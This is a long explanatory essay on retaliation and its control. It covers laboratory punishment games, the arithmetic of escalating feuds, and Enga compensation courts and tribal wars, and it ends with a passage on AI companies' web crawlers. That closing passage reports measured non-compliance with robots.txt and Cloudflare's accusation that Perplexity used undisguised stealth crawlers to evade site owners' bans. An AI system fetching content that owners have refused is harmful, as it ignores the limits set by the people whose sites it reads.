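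In an invented example, two players earn 0.55 for every unit in the common account and the other two earn only 0.25. If all four contribute 20 units, the high-return players end with 44 each and the low-return players with 20, the same as if nobody had contributed. If the low-return players contribute 5 units each and the others still contribute 20, all four end with 27.5.

A low earner who contributes 5 is a free rider if everybody should give the same amount, but he has done his full part if everybody should end up with the same amount. If a high earner punishes him, he sees the punishment as an unprovoked attack, and she sees his retaliation as defiance. The Maine lobstermen who fished legally across a zone line were in a similar position.

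*I dare you to punish me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012) reports that players in a public goods game often retaliated, and some carried on long, expensive vendettas, especially when the first punishment had been unjustified or ambiguous. Cooperation still rose. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, both punishment and vendettas were rare. This may be because a player with a single partner can respond to bad behaviour by withdrawing cooperation, which in a group would also hurt members who had done nothing wrong.

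Talking can help people settle on a norm before anyone enforces it. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2021), in *Covenants before the swords*, studied groups whose members benefited unequally from cooperation. Contributions and earnings were higher when members could both talk and punish than when they could do only one. Most agreements were a compromise between maximising total earnings and sharing them equally. But groups whose members had already been punishing one another were much less likely to reach an agreement afterwards, which is a good reason for neighbours to try a telephone call before any penalty.

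Even very short messages may help groups cooperate. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, divided 192 students in Valencia into 48 groups whose members could punish and counter-punish. In some groups, a punisher could also tell the target how much one should contribute and choose one of three reasons, for example that everyone would be better off. In others, anyone who counter-punished had to write a message to their target. Both kinds of message raised contributions and earnings, but allowing both together did not raise them further. There was some evidence that players also retaliated less. The students often used the compulsory messages to discuss contributions, so it is unclear how much having to explain oneself mattered compared with having the chance to talk.

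### Does discussion cool people down?

In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) tested whether people retaliate less when they have to discuss their response with others first. The participants were 336 students at the University of York. Some played as individuals, and others played in teams of three that chatted online for a minute before each decision. Each team member then entered a number, and the middle number became the team's choice.

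Teams behaved much as individuals did. The chance to punish and hit back did not significantly raise contributions or earnings for either. Players punished below-average contributors about five times as heavily as everyone else, so most punishment hit the intended people. Yet those who punished low contributors suffered roughly as much retaliation as those who punished high contributors.

Two assistants read the chats and marked the motives they found. Teams were more likely to hit back when someone proposed it out of anger or another emotion, and none of the other motives the assistants could reliably identify predicted retaliation. This evidence is a little circular, since a team in which someone proposes retaliation is more likely to retaliate. Nikiforakis also found that people hit back partly for strategic reasons, presumably to discourage the next punishment. Still, if anger drives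 most retaliation, a minute's discussion among people who share the same grievance may do little to reduce it.

A forced pause might reduce retaliation. In *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* (2024), couples played a competitive game in which the winner of each round chose the strength of a noise blast for the loser. Partners closely matched each other's blasts. A compulsory break before choosing reduced their negative feelings, and it also led to weaker blasts when those feelings were strong.

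### Gossip and withheld help

Someone who fears retaliation can choose a sanction that is harder to avenge. *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014) compared two sanctions among passengers who did not know they were in an experiment. People punished strangers who broke a norm both by confronting them and by refusing to help them, but confronted them less often when they could withhold help. Strangers did not reward people for confronting an offender, so doing so brought no obvious benefit.

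Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach returned to the railway stations in Cologne for a larger test, reported in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (2016). An actress dropped either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish on the platform near a waiting passenger. Some passengers then saw her accidentally spill a pile of books. Only 13 per cent of them helped her if she had dropped a cup, whereas in the 2014 study 43 per cent had helped a woman who had not littered. Across both kinds of litter, about 20 per cent of passengers confronted the actress when she did not spill the books, and 9 per cent when she did.

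Refusing help was therefore the more common sanction, and it was safer, because nobody could easily hold it against the passenger. But for the same reason it may have taught the litterer little, since she might have concluded that people in Cologne are unhelpful. Withholding help works better between neighbours such as the Shasta ranchers, who know what they have done to each other and can guess why a neighbour has withheld a favour.

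Passengers punished the woman with the bag of rubbish no more often, and no more harshly, than the woman with the cup, although other passengers surveyed thought the bag was worse. Among those who said they would be bothered but would do nothing, 67 per cent gave fear of retaliation as their reason for the bag, against 54 per cent for the cup. Someone who drops a whole bag may seem more likely to retaliate. Strangers left to themselves don't seem to punish worse offences more harshly, at least over litter. Communities that do, such as the villages below Mount Fuji, usually have a guard or a group backing the punisher.

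*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* likewise reports that people decide whether to confront offenders or punish them indirectly based on the risk of retaliation, their own feelings, and how much they would gain from changing the offender's behaviour.

Gossip has an advantage over withheld help because it can reach people the offender has yet to meet. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared gossip with costly punishment in a four-round public goods game played online by 265 people. Some players could send a note about a group member to that person's future partners, at no cost. Others could punish at the usual rate, spending 1 unit to deduct 3 from the person punished. Some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

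Players contributed 7.4 units a round when they could gossip and 6.4 when they could not, a borderline significant difference. Punishment had no clear overall effect on contributions, though it seemed to help in the last two rounds. The effects on earnings were much larger. Being able to gossip raised players' total earnings from about 56 units to 64, while being able to punish lowered them from 65 to 55.

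Players who could gossip but not punish earned only about 3 units more than players who could do neither. Among players who could punish, the option to gossip raised earnings by 13 units. Most of the benefit therefore came from people gossiping when they would otherwise have paid to hurt someone. Graduated sanctions should work this way, with a cheap sanction reducing the use of an expensive one.

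The benefit also lasted after players could no longer gossip. In a later game without gossip or punishment, players who had previously been able to gossip entrusted more to a partner and returned 40 per cent of what they received, instead of 32 per cent.

But the design of the comparison favoured gossip. Players could gossip for free but had to pay a lot to punish, and the Melbourne experiment suggests that four rounds are too few for punishment to repay its cost. The gossip notes also went to people who were certain to deal with the target next. No player was in the position of Frank Ellis, who had little to lose if his neighbours thought badly of him.

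### How damage adds up

Whether an exchange of harms dies out depends mainly on the retaliation ratio. If the first act does h dollars of damage and each reply does r times the harm that provoked it, the total after n acts is

h + hr + hr² + … = h × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), for any r other than 1.

If the first act does 100 dollars of harm and each side then returns 80 per cent of the harm it has just suffered, the losses run 100, 80, 64 and so on. They total about 446 dollars after ten acts and never exceed 500, however long the exchange continues. If each side instead returns 120 per cent, the tenth act alone does 516 dollars of harm and the total reaches about 2,600. If each side returns exactly the harm it suffered, the total rises by 100 dollars with each act until somebody stops.

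The difference between taking back 0.8 and 1.2 times what was lost would be hard to see in a single reply. A farmer who has lost five bales might take four or six in return, and he may not be certain how many he lost. But if both neighbours keep to 1.2, the amount taken grows without limit.

People who let harms pass sharply lower the average ratio of retaliation to punishment. In Nikiforakis's fixed groups, targets answered 30 per cent of punishments, so the ratio would have exceeded 1 only if the average reply had been more than three times as harsh as the punishment. This may be why most groups in these experiments don't feud. But a low average does little to protect two people who both retaliate every time. One such pair is enough to start a feud, and others may then join in.

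Real ratios also change as a quarrel develops. *Men's impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* (2025) describes opponents in a similar contest whose retaliation rose and fell in cycles. One side escalated, the other tried to calm things down and then matched the escalation, and the first side backed off. The simple formula is best for judging whether an exchange is escalating or calming down at a given moment.

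### One mistake between two fair players

Strict tit-for-tat uses a ratio of 1, since each player repeats what the other did last. This seems fair, but it works badly when someone makes a mistake. Suppose a rancher and a farmer each choose every week whether to respect the boundary. Each gets 3 points if both respect it and 1 if neither does. If only one crosses it, that person gets 5 and the other gets 0.

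They respect the boundary for three weeks. In the fourth, the rancher's gate blows open and her cattle cross. The next weeks go as follows:

| Week | Rancher | Farmer | Points (rancher, farmer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | respects | respects | 3, 3 |
| 4 | crosses by mistake | respects | 5, 0 |
| 5 | respects | crosses in reply | 0, 5 |
| 6 | crosses in reply | respects | 5, 0 |
| 7 | respects | crosses in reply | 0, 5 |

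The two can go on like this indefinitely. Each averages 2.5 points a week instead of 3, and each can truthfully claim to have only ever answered the other's last crossing. A second mistake might end the crossings if the neighbour due to retaliate forgets. But if the neighbour due to behave crosses by accident, both cross in the same week, and strict tit-for-tat then keeps them both crossing every week for 1 point each.

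Forgiving some offences ends the alternating retaliation. If each player lets one crossing in three pass, chosen at random, a single mistake leads to two retaliations on average, and the chance of ten or more is below 2 per cent. The expected retaliation is two thirds of the harm that provoked it, so a first harm of 100 dollars leads to about 300 dollars of damage in total.

The reason to forgive a third, and no more, lies in the payoffs. If the rancher deliberately crosses once, she gains 2 points that week, because she gets 5 instead of 3. The following week she respects the boundary again and accepts whatever the farmer does. If he retaliates, she gets 0 instead of 3. When he forgives a share q of crossings, her expected loss is 3 × (1 − q), and an occasional crossing pays if

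2 > 3 × (1 − q), which means q > 1/3.

A neighbour who intended to cross every week would be easier to deter. Against a farmer who forgave a share q of crossings, she would average 1 + 4q points, which exceeds 3 only if he forgave more than half. The limit of one third is therefore needed to deter people who would cheat now and then. It also assumes that next week matters as much to the rancher as this week. If she were about to move away, the farmer could forgive only a smaller share, or none, and still deter her.

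The forgiveness has to be unpredictable, because a rancher who knew that the farmer ignored every third crossing would time her deliberate crossings to go unpunished. Real neighbours can do better than forgiving at random. The farmer can ask whether the gate blew open, and an apology and a mended latch give him a good deal of information that tit-for-tat players can never get.

### Pressing harder than one intends

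Two people trying to get exactly even may still escalate if each underestimates the harm he does. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, demonstrated something like this with six pairs of people and a device that measured how hard they pressed. Each person rested a left index finger in a mould. The partners took turns pressing down on each other's finger, and the experimenters told each to match the force he had just felt. Neither knew the other's instructions.

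The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent a turn, and each partner could honestly have complained that the other was pressing harder. The force started at 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams, and increased by an average of 3.2 newtons over eight turns.

Another 12 people then tried to match a force by pressing on their own finger, and they consistently pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control a motor that did the pressing. Shergill and colleagues attribute this to the brain predicting the effects of the body's own movements and dulling the resulting sensation, so that a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

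Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, found that the escalation has limits. They started some exchanges with much stronger forces, up to 10 newtons. People pressed too hard when copying forces below about 2 newtons and too lightly when copying larger ones, so pairs separated by a curtain settled at a moderate force whether they started high or low. When partners faced each other, most pressed more lightly, and the force quickly faded.

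The later experiment suggests that the original pairs would have levelled off if they had continued. It also raises doubts that dulled sensation is the whole explanation, since a curtain shouldn't change what a finger feels. Takagi and colleagues could not tell whether the other person's gaze, closeness or visible reaction made the difference.

Neither experiment involved a grievance, and cutting a lobster trap doesn't put pressure on anyone's finger, but the arithmetic is similar. If two neighbours each count the harm they do at three quarters of its real value and try to get exactly even, each will do about 1.33 times the harm he suffered. Someone who wants the quarrel to shrink would therefore have to aim to do clearly less harm than he thinks he suffered. It may also help if he has to see the other person's face, which he can avoid by cutting ropes in the fog.

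### What players in a laboratory cannot do

The mildest punishment in most of these games is already a fine. A player can't telephone, tie a knot round a buoy or accept an apology, and Andrighetto and colleagues argue that these limits may account for much of the damage punishment does in laboratories. Without an explanation, the target may not realise that a norm is involved and take the fine as a personal attack. Van Klingeren and Buskens tested graduated penalties, which are closer to the steps neighbours take, but their experiment doesn't show how such penalties would fare against determined revenge.

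Players also have equal power. Any player can spend 1 unit to take 3 units away from any other, whereas Frank Ellis could answer a small claim with a countersuit for many times the amount. Nikiforakis suspects that free riders outside the laboratory are often stronger than the people they exploit. If so, fear would keep even more people from punishing them.

Keeping money out of a common account is a different offence from entering someone else's field, because it harms everyone a little and nobody in particular has the right or the duty to respond. In *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions*, Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis (2014) used a game with a definite victim, in which one player could take money from another and a third could punish the taker. When takers could punish them in return, third players punished much less. Yet takers took no more than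 before, which the researchers found puzzling. Perhaps many takers had already decided how much to take, whatever the consequences.

The stakes in these games are small, and everyone knows when the game will end. Students in York earned about £14 for an hour's work, whereas a farmer in a real dispute might lose a winter's feed. Players can also punish in the last round without facing retaliation, which neighbours can rarely do. A few players in the study by Fehl and colleagues seem to have waited until then to punish.

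Players in these games also have nobody to retaliate for them, so a player who has lost all his money in a round can't strike back until the next one. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that outside the laboratory even killing an opponent doesn't end the danger, since a friend or relative can still take revenge.

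## Land, killing and compensation among the Enga of Papua New Guinea

When an Enga man is killed in a quarrel, several hundred people usually have a claim against the killer's side. The Enga number about half a million and live in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, where most grow sweet potatoes and raise pigs. Each belongs to a *clan*, a group of roughly 300 to 1,000 people who trace their descent through men and marry outside the group. Clan members defend their land together, and nobody may sell or give any of it to outsiders. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner has studied the Enga since 1985, and she and her Enga colleagues collected most of the figures on Enga wars and courts.

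### From a loose pig to a war

Some Enga quarrels resembled those in Shasta County. Wiessner, in *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (2020), attributes most property damage to pigs in other people's gardens. Some gardeners were too lazy to fence properly, and some owners left their pigs untied, hoping they would feed in a neighbour's garden. Other quarrels began with theft, debt, adultery or a drunken fight.

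An injured person can complain at several levels. The first is a *wari* (worry) court, a public gathering where local leaders mediate on the spot after each side pays them the same small sum. If that fails, a village court of five or more magistrates hears the case in the open air. Quarrels that might set clans against each other can go to a higher branch called Operation Mekim Save, where senior magistrates from the whole district listen until both sides agree on a payment. The state also has district and national courts, with police and prisons, but people outside the towns seldom use them because lawyers cost too much, as in Shasta, and witnesses are afraid to testify.

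People often turn to violence before trying milder steps. In nearly half of the village court cases in Wiessner's study (153 of 333), people had used violent self-help before neighbours persuaded the two sides to let someone mediate.

A quarrel between members of different clans becomes a matter between the clans when their relatives take it up. In *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (University of Utah, 2012), Wiessner explains that after a brawl, a stolen pig, a rape or a killing, a clan has to show that it is strong enough to defend itself. It can do this by demanding and getting a payment. If the other side refuses or offers too little, or if angry men don't wait for the answer, a raid may follow. If someone dies in the raid, his clan has a much more serious grievance than a stolen pig.

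Anthropologists disagree about what such wars are for. Mervyn Meggitt, who also worked among the Enga, saw them as attempts to dominate neighbours and take what they had. Wiessner (2006), in *From Spears to M-16s*, argued that they were mostly retaliation, meant to restore a balance of power so that exchange between the groups could continue. Clans that intermarry would lose a good deal by destroying each other.

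Most of the land disputes in the village courts fit neither view, because they were between relatives. Families had lent spare land to kin who needed it, and now that the population was growing and land was worth money, they wanted it back. In 23 of the 58 disputes, the people living on the land had to leave, though in 14 of these they received some compensation for their improvements. In another 19, at least one side had to pay for an assault or arson before anyone would discuss the land. Elders who remembered old boundaries could still settle many cases, but they were dying. Specialised land courts had closed in the 1980s after some of their magistrates were murdered.

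### Village courts without police

The 333 cases came from three village courts in the Ambum valley, which Wiessner's team observed between 2008 and 2019. The magistrates never called the police or recommended jail. Wiessner had left murder and tribal fighting for separate study, and village courts handle only the less serious offences. Still, about half of the 35 assault victims had needed medical care, some for severed fingers or limbs or bush-knife wounds.

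In most cases the magistrates ordered compensation instead, up to a limit of 1,000 kina (about 330 US dollars). For theft or damage, the payment covered only the loss, because an extra penalty might have looked like taking sides. On the deterrence condition alone, this should encourage theft, because a thief who pays for a stolen pig only when he is caught gains on average.

The deterrent seems to be how compensation is raised after the hearing. The team followed up 42 cases to see who paid, and counted 116 major contributors, 39 per cent of whom were distant relatives or unrelated. But in three cases nobody helped, because the person who owed the money was stingy or uncooperative or had offended repeatedly. The penalty can therefore rise with each offence even if the court orders the same sum every time. If the order is for 600 kina, a popular young man on his first offence might pay 100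 and his supporters the rest, while a man whose supporters will no longer help him pays all 600.

Supporters also adjusted the sum, paying more than the court had ordered in 27 of the 42 cases. These included all nine assaults, which people feared might lead to more violence. In ten cases they paid less, sometimes after neighbours had urged a complainant to accept what a poor man could afford. These adjustments probably help keep the peace, since about a third of the rulings had left one side dissatisfied.

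The study shows convincingly that people preferred compensation, but not that it reformed offenders better than jail would have, because there was no comparable group of jailed offenders. Some of the courts' influence may also come from state backing. *Grassroots Law in Papua New Guinea*, which examines village courts in Wapenamanda, another part of Enga, describes people who wanted strong legal authority and saw it in the officials and police officers who served as magistrates.

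### When the whole clan is liable

If a man from one clan kills a man from another, the victim's relatives hold the killer's whole clan responsible. They can demand payment from all its members, and in a war they may kill any of them. This is common elsewhere too. Broadstreet's *Revenge*, an essay on vengeance research, cites a survey of 192 societies that found revenge by kin groups in 90 per cent of them.

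Group liability of this kind solves a problem that the Maine lobstermen faced, which was that they often couldn't tell which of several men had cut their traps. A clan that finds one of its men dead in his garden only needs to know which clan the killers came from.

Group liability also gives clan members a strong reason to restrain one another. Suppose a man in a clan of 200 men kills a neighbour, and the neighbour's relatives intend to kill any one of the 200 in return. The killer has a 1 in 200 chance of being the one who dies. The other 199 men bear nearly all the danger, so they will want to stop him. If they can't, group liability protects him, because someone else will probably die for what he did. It therefore deters killing only as long as a clan can control its members.

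Compensation is also shared across the clan. If a hundred households owe fifty pigs for a death, each gives up half a pig. The clan can therefore pay a sum that would ruin the killer if he paid alone, but losing half a pig does little to deter him. The rest of the deterrence has to come from his relatives, who may refuse to pay next time.

Group liability is so dangerous because most of the people who suffer under it have done nothing wrong. The avengers may think that one death for another makes things even, but the second victim's brothers and other relatives see the murder of an innocent man. Each death can therefore bring new people into the feud, even if the original killer is long gone.

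The duty to support one's group can also keep a war going. A 2026 analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that highland communities press wage-earning relatives to help buy weapons and ostracise those who refuse. Relatives face much the same pressure to contribute to compensation.

### How a payment saves face

Around 1850, after long periods of war, Enga clans began giving pigs and other valuables to their enemies to make peace. They had reason to want peace because fighting made trade difficult in the *Tee*, their ceremonial exchange network, which eventually linked some 60,000 people and hundreds of thousands of pigs.

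A clan may want to stop fighting, but if it lets a killing pass, other neighbours may conclude that they can attack it safely. In *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh (2023) argue that a victim loses whatever the offender took or damaged and also becomes more likely to be harmed again, because people have seen someone exploit him. Revenge can reduce the risk of further harm, but it invites counter-revenge. Compensation can both make up for the original loss and reduce that risk, provided it is large enough to show everyone that harming him was expensive and small enough that the offender still prefers paying to fighting.

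A clan that receives fifty pigs in front of a crowd has therefore shown its strength without killing anyone. The clan that pays can also avoid looking weak, because a large payment shows how many supporters it can call on. Clans in Enga often pay considerably more than they agreed to, partly for the sake of their honour. A clan can also pay for a death and still say it was an accident, because Enga courts usually ignore intent and require people to make good any harm they cause.

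Who receives the payment also matters. The guards below Mount Fuji could drink the sake they collected in fines, but in Enga the pigs go to the people who would otherwise retaliate, which gives them something to lose by resuming the fight. Compensation can also cause quarrels. Of 533 disputes that Wiessner's team observed at Operation Mekim Save in Wabag, the provincial capital, 32 were about how to share a payment.

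Fitouchi and Singh found in records from the Kiowa of North America, the Mentawai of Indonesia and the Nuer of South Sudan that outsiders to a dispute mostly tried to reconcile the two sides and rarely punished anyone. They also cite Enga figures as showing that compensation followed 98 per cent of all offences, which slightly overstates the evidence. According to the University of Utah's account, 98 per cent of cases in the intertribal court led to a compensation order, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. Some of those negotiations may have failed, and many offences never reached the court.

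### What rifles did to an old system

Australian colonial officers suppressed warfare from the 1950s, but it returned in the years before independence in 1975. Until 1990 the Enga fought with bows and arrows because they had rejected guns, which would cause carnage. Wiessner remembers taking her lunch up a hill in the 1980s to watch a battle, which she compares to a football game.

In 1990 some young men began using guns, and their enemies had to find guns too. They used shotguns at first and later added military rifles, which they bought from businessmen and politicians or obtained through the police and army. Ambushes and raids replaced pitched battles, and clans hired gunmen from elsewhere, known as "Rambos" or *hiremen*.

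More powerful weapons can make an old system of retaliation unstable even if nobody becomes more vengeful. Suppose a clan has lost one man and sends raiders to take one life. With bows, they may kill one man or none. With automatic rifles, they may kill four before they get away, leaving the other side with three extra deaths to avenge. Both clans may still be aiming for what their grandfathers considered fair, but the retaliation ratio has risen well above one.

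Guns also changed who could start or stop a war. *Youths, elders, and the wages of war in Enga province* (Wiessner 2010) describes a reversal of power between older men and youths. One elder told Wiessner that when he tried to settle a conflict in the old way, young men with rifles told him that his day had come and gone. The Lowy Institute quotes a similar observation from 2005, that the few young men with guns now decided whether to fight. Group liability had relied on elders who could restrain hot-headed members. By the 1990s a young man with a rifle could commit his whole clan to a war that most of its members didn't want.

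Hired gunmen weakened that control further. A hireman comes from another group and can go home afterwards, while the gardens and children of the clan that hired him remain within reach of the enemy.

### Why the wars grew smaller

*Toward peace* (Wiessner and Pupu 2012) examines 501 Enga wars and 129 customary court sessions. According to the University of Utah's summary, the wars killed 4,816 people between 1991 and 2010, about 1 per cent of the population, or roughly 50 deaths a year per 100,000 people. Wars before colonial rule had killed 3.7 people on average. The average was 19 in 1991–95, 17 and 10 in the next two five-year periods, and 5 in 2006–10. From the first period to the last, the share of wars with one to five deaths rose from 23 to 74 per cent, and the share with more than 50 deaths fell from 9 to 1 per cent.

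Meanwhile, the number of wars rose until about 2009 and was low only in 2010 and 2011. The averages also indicate an increase, since the mean over all twenty years was only 9.6 deaths per war, which is possible only if well over half the wars took place in the second decade. For most of the period, then, clans fought more often but stopped sooner.

Incomplete records could account for some of the change. The figures came partly from village courts, which may have missed small wars during the chaos of the 1990s and recorded them better later. But for large wars to have been as frequent in 2006–10 as in 1991–95, the total number of wars would have had to rise about ninefold. Better records are unlikely to explain a rise that large. The figure of 3.7 is less reliable, because it rests on historical accounts of 84 wars over 350 years, and people may have forgotten many others.

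Wiessner gives three reasons for the turn towards peace. People were exhausted, since fighting had driven many of them off their land, burned schools and missions, and emptied whole valleys. Village courts gave them a familiar way to stop. The churches, to which most Enga belong, gave them a reason for peace that they could state in public, though Wiessner doesn't think Christianity ended wars by itself. *Collective Action for War and for Peace* (Wiessner 2019) describes how organisers of both war and peace combine practical arguments with emotion and ritual to win over people who want different things. A church festival can provide the emotion and ritual.

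It is hard to say how much the courts contributed to the decline. A 1974 law had created village courts, and Operation Mekim Save dated from 1982, so the courts existed throughout the worst years and their existence alone can't explain the decline. By the later 2000s, however, magistrates had mobile phones and better vehicles and could reach trouble before it spread. This supports the case for the courts, since quick mediation would produce wars that stop after three deaths. But exhaustion, religion and faster mediation all arrived at about the same time in one province, and there is no similar province for comparison.

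The decline might also have been part of a longer cycle. Wiessner's 2010 paper describes intense wars in the early nineteenth century, followed by a hundred years in which the Enga mostly kept warfare in check. If periods of war tend to end on their own, whatever people are doing at the time will appear to have worked. The psychologist Steven Pinker told Bower, a reporter for Science News, that the Enga's methods could not keep order in a complex society without a state, and that even at their most peaceful the Enga had several times the homicide rate of modern Western countries.

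### The return of mass killing

In 2012, Wiessner told Live Science that "there are almost no wars now" (*Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare*), but this did not last. PINA's *More than 60 bodies recovered from PNG* (2024) reports that more than 60 bodies were recovered after fighting in Enga in February 2024. In 2006–10, only one war in a hundred had killed that many people. In September 2024, the government authorised lethal force against violence near the Porgera gold mine in the west of the province. In October, security forces there shot six people, killing one.

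*Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?* (O'Regan, 2026) compared rainfall with records of violence from 1980 to 2024 and found Enga to be the main outlier among the provinces. Violence there clustered around Porgera, where people have long fought over land and mining royalties. O'Regan argues that landslides and floods worsen the conflict by pushing families onto land that other groups claim. The statistical link between rainfall and violence was weak, and he infers the role of displacement rather than measuring it.

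The best account of recent fighting is *Women trafficked, kids taught to shoot in PNG's tribal warfare industry* (Faa and Gunga, 2026), for which reporters visited a valley in Enga. Smith Thomas, a former war leader they interviewed, and his allies estimated that their side had lost about 800 people in the past seven years. That would be about 114 a year on one side of one conflict, nearly half the yearly toll for the whole province between 1991 and 2010. The figure is a fighter's own estimate, but even half as many deaths would be hard to reconcile with a lasting peace.

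Thomas said that boys of seven or eight went into battle because they had to avenge fathers and brothers. Men in his village admitted giving women and girls to hired gunmen as payment, and said they needed the gunmen to protect the clan's boundaries. By contrast, Wiessner had observed a few years earlier that people were gradually coming to accept men who refused to fight.

The return of large wars shows that the courts had not brought a permanent peace, but it does less to weaken Wiessner and Pupu's account of how compensation works. They had warned in 2012 that discontented young men and conflict over natural resources might start another round of fighting. They also thought that as clans grew, members would become less willing to contribute to compensation for relatives they barely knew, and without those contributions group liability leaves only revenge. The village courts went on settling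 cases about pigs and marriages through the 2010s, so a system that handles small quarrels well can evidently exist alongside one that fails at large ones. However, an account in which courts bring peace when people are tired of war, and fail when they aren't, is almost impossible to prove wrong.

By March 2026 Thomas's side had made a peace deal and agreed to give up its guns. He said he was tired of fighting, which fits Wiessner's first reason, though it is unclear whether magistrates or compensation played a part. The state has also tried harder to punish killers. After killings in the Laiagam area in June, police asked two communities to stay calm and let the law take its course (Jimal 2026, *Enga PPC Says the Law Will Take Its Course Following Killings*). In August a man from Laiagam received sentences totalling 50 years for two killings (Jimal 2026, *Enga Provincial Police Command Welcomes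 50 Years Combine Imprisonment*). Prison stops a killer from killing again, which compensation can't do, but it doesn't provide the victims' relatives with pigs or improve their clan's standing.

Disarmament is harder still, because a clan that surrenders its rifles first is vulnerable to one that keeps them. The men Faa and Gunga met called their guns protection. Five people died when tribesmen in Enga resisted a police raid for weapons. The national government has announced a gun amnesty. Dumavi (2026), in *Ipatas Backs Gun Amnesty in Enga Province*, reports that Enga's governor supported it in August and asked for more police, but complained that nobody had formally briefed the provinces on how it would work.

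## Website owners and the crawlers of AI companies

The owner of a website often can't tell who sent the program that copied all its pages overnight, whereas an Enga clan that loses a man usually knows which clan to hold responsible. Such a program, called a *crawler*, fetches a web page and then the pages it links to. Copying what the pages contain is called *scraping*. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s, and most owners put up with them because searches brought visitors.

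In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of crawler that AI companies use. Training crawlers collect text for building the companies' models. Assistant crawlers fetch a page when a user's question calls for it, and search crawlers gather pages for AI search engines.

Since 1994, website owners have been able to post requests to crawlers in *robots.txt*, a file at a standard address on the site. Each entry names a crawler, or all of them, and lists the pages it may or may not fetch. To ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site, an owner writes an entry with "GPTBot" on one line and "Disallow: /" on the next. But the file doesn't block crawlers, and unlike a knot tied in a lobsterman's buoy rope, it gives no sign that the owner could do worse.

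Website owners began using robots.txt against AI companies almost as soon as they could. OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot in August 2023. Paul Calvano's blog post *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025) counts almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot that month and 578,000 by November. Most sites still have no such rule. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examines 3.4 million sites in five European countries and finds that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.7 per cent in Germany to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic.

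### Which crawlers comply

The best evidence on compliance comes from Duke University, where Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*) changed the robots.txt file on one busy university site every two weeks. They first closed only three minor addresses, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to stay within one section of the site, and finally to fetch nothing. At the university's request, they exempted eight bots, mostly search engine crawlers, from the two strictest versions.

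The researchers scored each bot by the share of its behaviour that followed the rule. Under the full ban, for example, the score was the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt, which bots may always read.

| Type of bot | 30-second wait | One section only | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI training crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
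| Crawlers for search marketing | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Browsers run by scripts | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All types in the study | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. This is true of the overall average, although many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to, but AI assistants and training crawlers complied best with the full ban. The scores for AI assistants are identical to those of OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, so they describe a single program. OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's crawler also scored 100 per cent under the full ban. Apple's crawler scored 4 per cent, although Apple had promised to comply, and the crawler from ByteDance, which had made no such promise, scored 3 per cent.

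A total ban may be easier to program for than a partial one. The order of the versions may also have mattered, because a crawler that rarely reads the file could have been following an old version. Fifteen of the 47 bots in each of the two strictest phases never fetched the file. Fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked it again within a week.

For *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) built the website of an imaginary company, with billions of possible pages, and let every crawler in. In five months, OpenAI's GPTBot made 151 million requests but fetched robots.txt, the file where owners post bans, only five times. ClaudeBot made 63 million requests and fetched the file almost 245,000 times. These figures don't measure compliance, since Silvers banned nobody. OpenAI may also share one copy of the file among its crawlers, as its search crawler fetched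 it 195,000 times. If it doesn't, an owner who posts a new ban could wait weeks for GPTBot to find it.

### Blocking

If asking a crawler to stay away fails, an owner can set the server to block it based on the name it gives, its network address or its behaviour. This works well against crawlers that give their real names, but others can change their address or borrow a name. Kim and colleagues found that 33 of 9,103 requests in Googlebot's name came from about two dozen networks that probably had nothing to do with Google. Owners can also make visitors solve a puzzle before entering, but puzzles annoy people, and AI has become good at solving them.

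Most owners leave the work of refusing AI crawlers to a company such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites and sells protection against bots. By August 2025, more than 2.5 million sites were using its tools to refuse AI training, either by posting a request or by blocking the crawlers.

Blocking can also hurt the owner and people with no part in the dispute. Search Engine Journal notes that a site that blocks both OpenAI's search crawler and its assistant loses its place in ChatGPT's search results. Many owners also block the crawler of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, because AI companies train on it. Researchers use the archive too, and Lawenda found that site lists drawn from it missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs because they didn't include sites that had refused its crawler.

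### The accusation against Perplexity

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions from web pages, of disguising its crawlers. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, reports that Cloudflare customers had complained. These customers had banned Perplexity's two declared crawlers in robots.txt and also blocked them, but Perplexity could still describe their pages.

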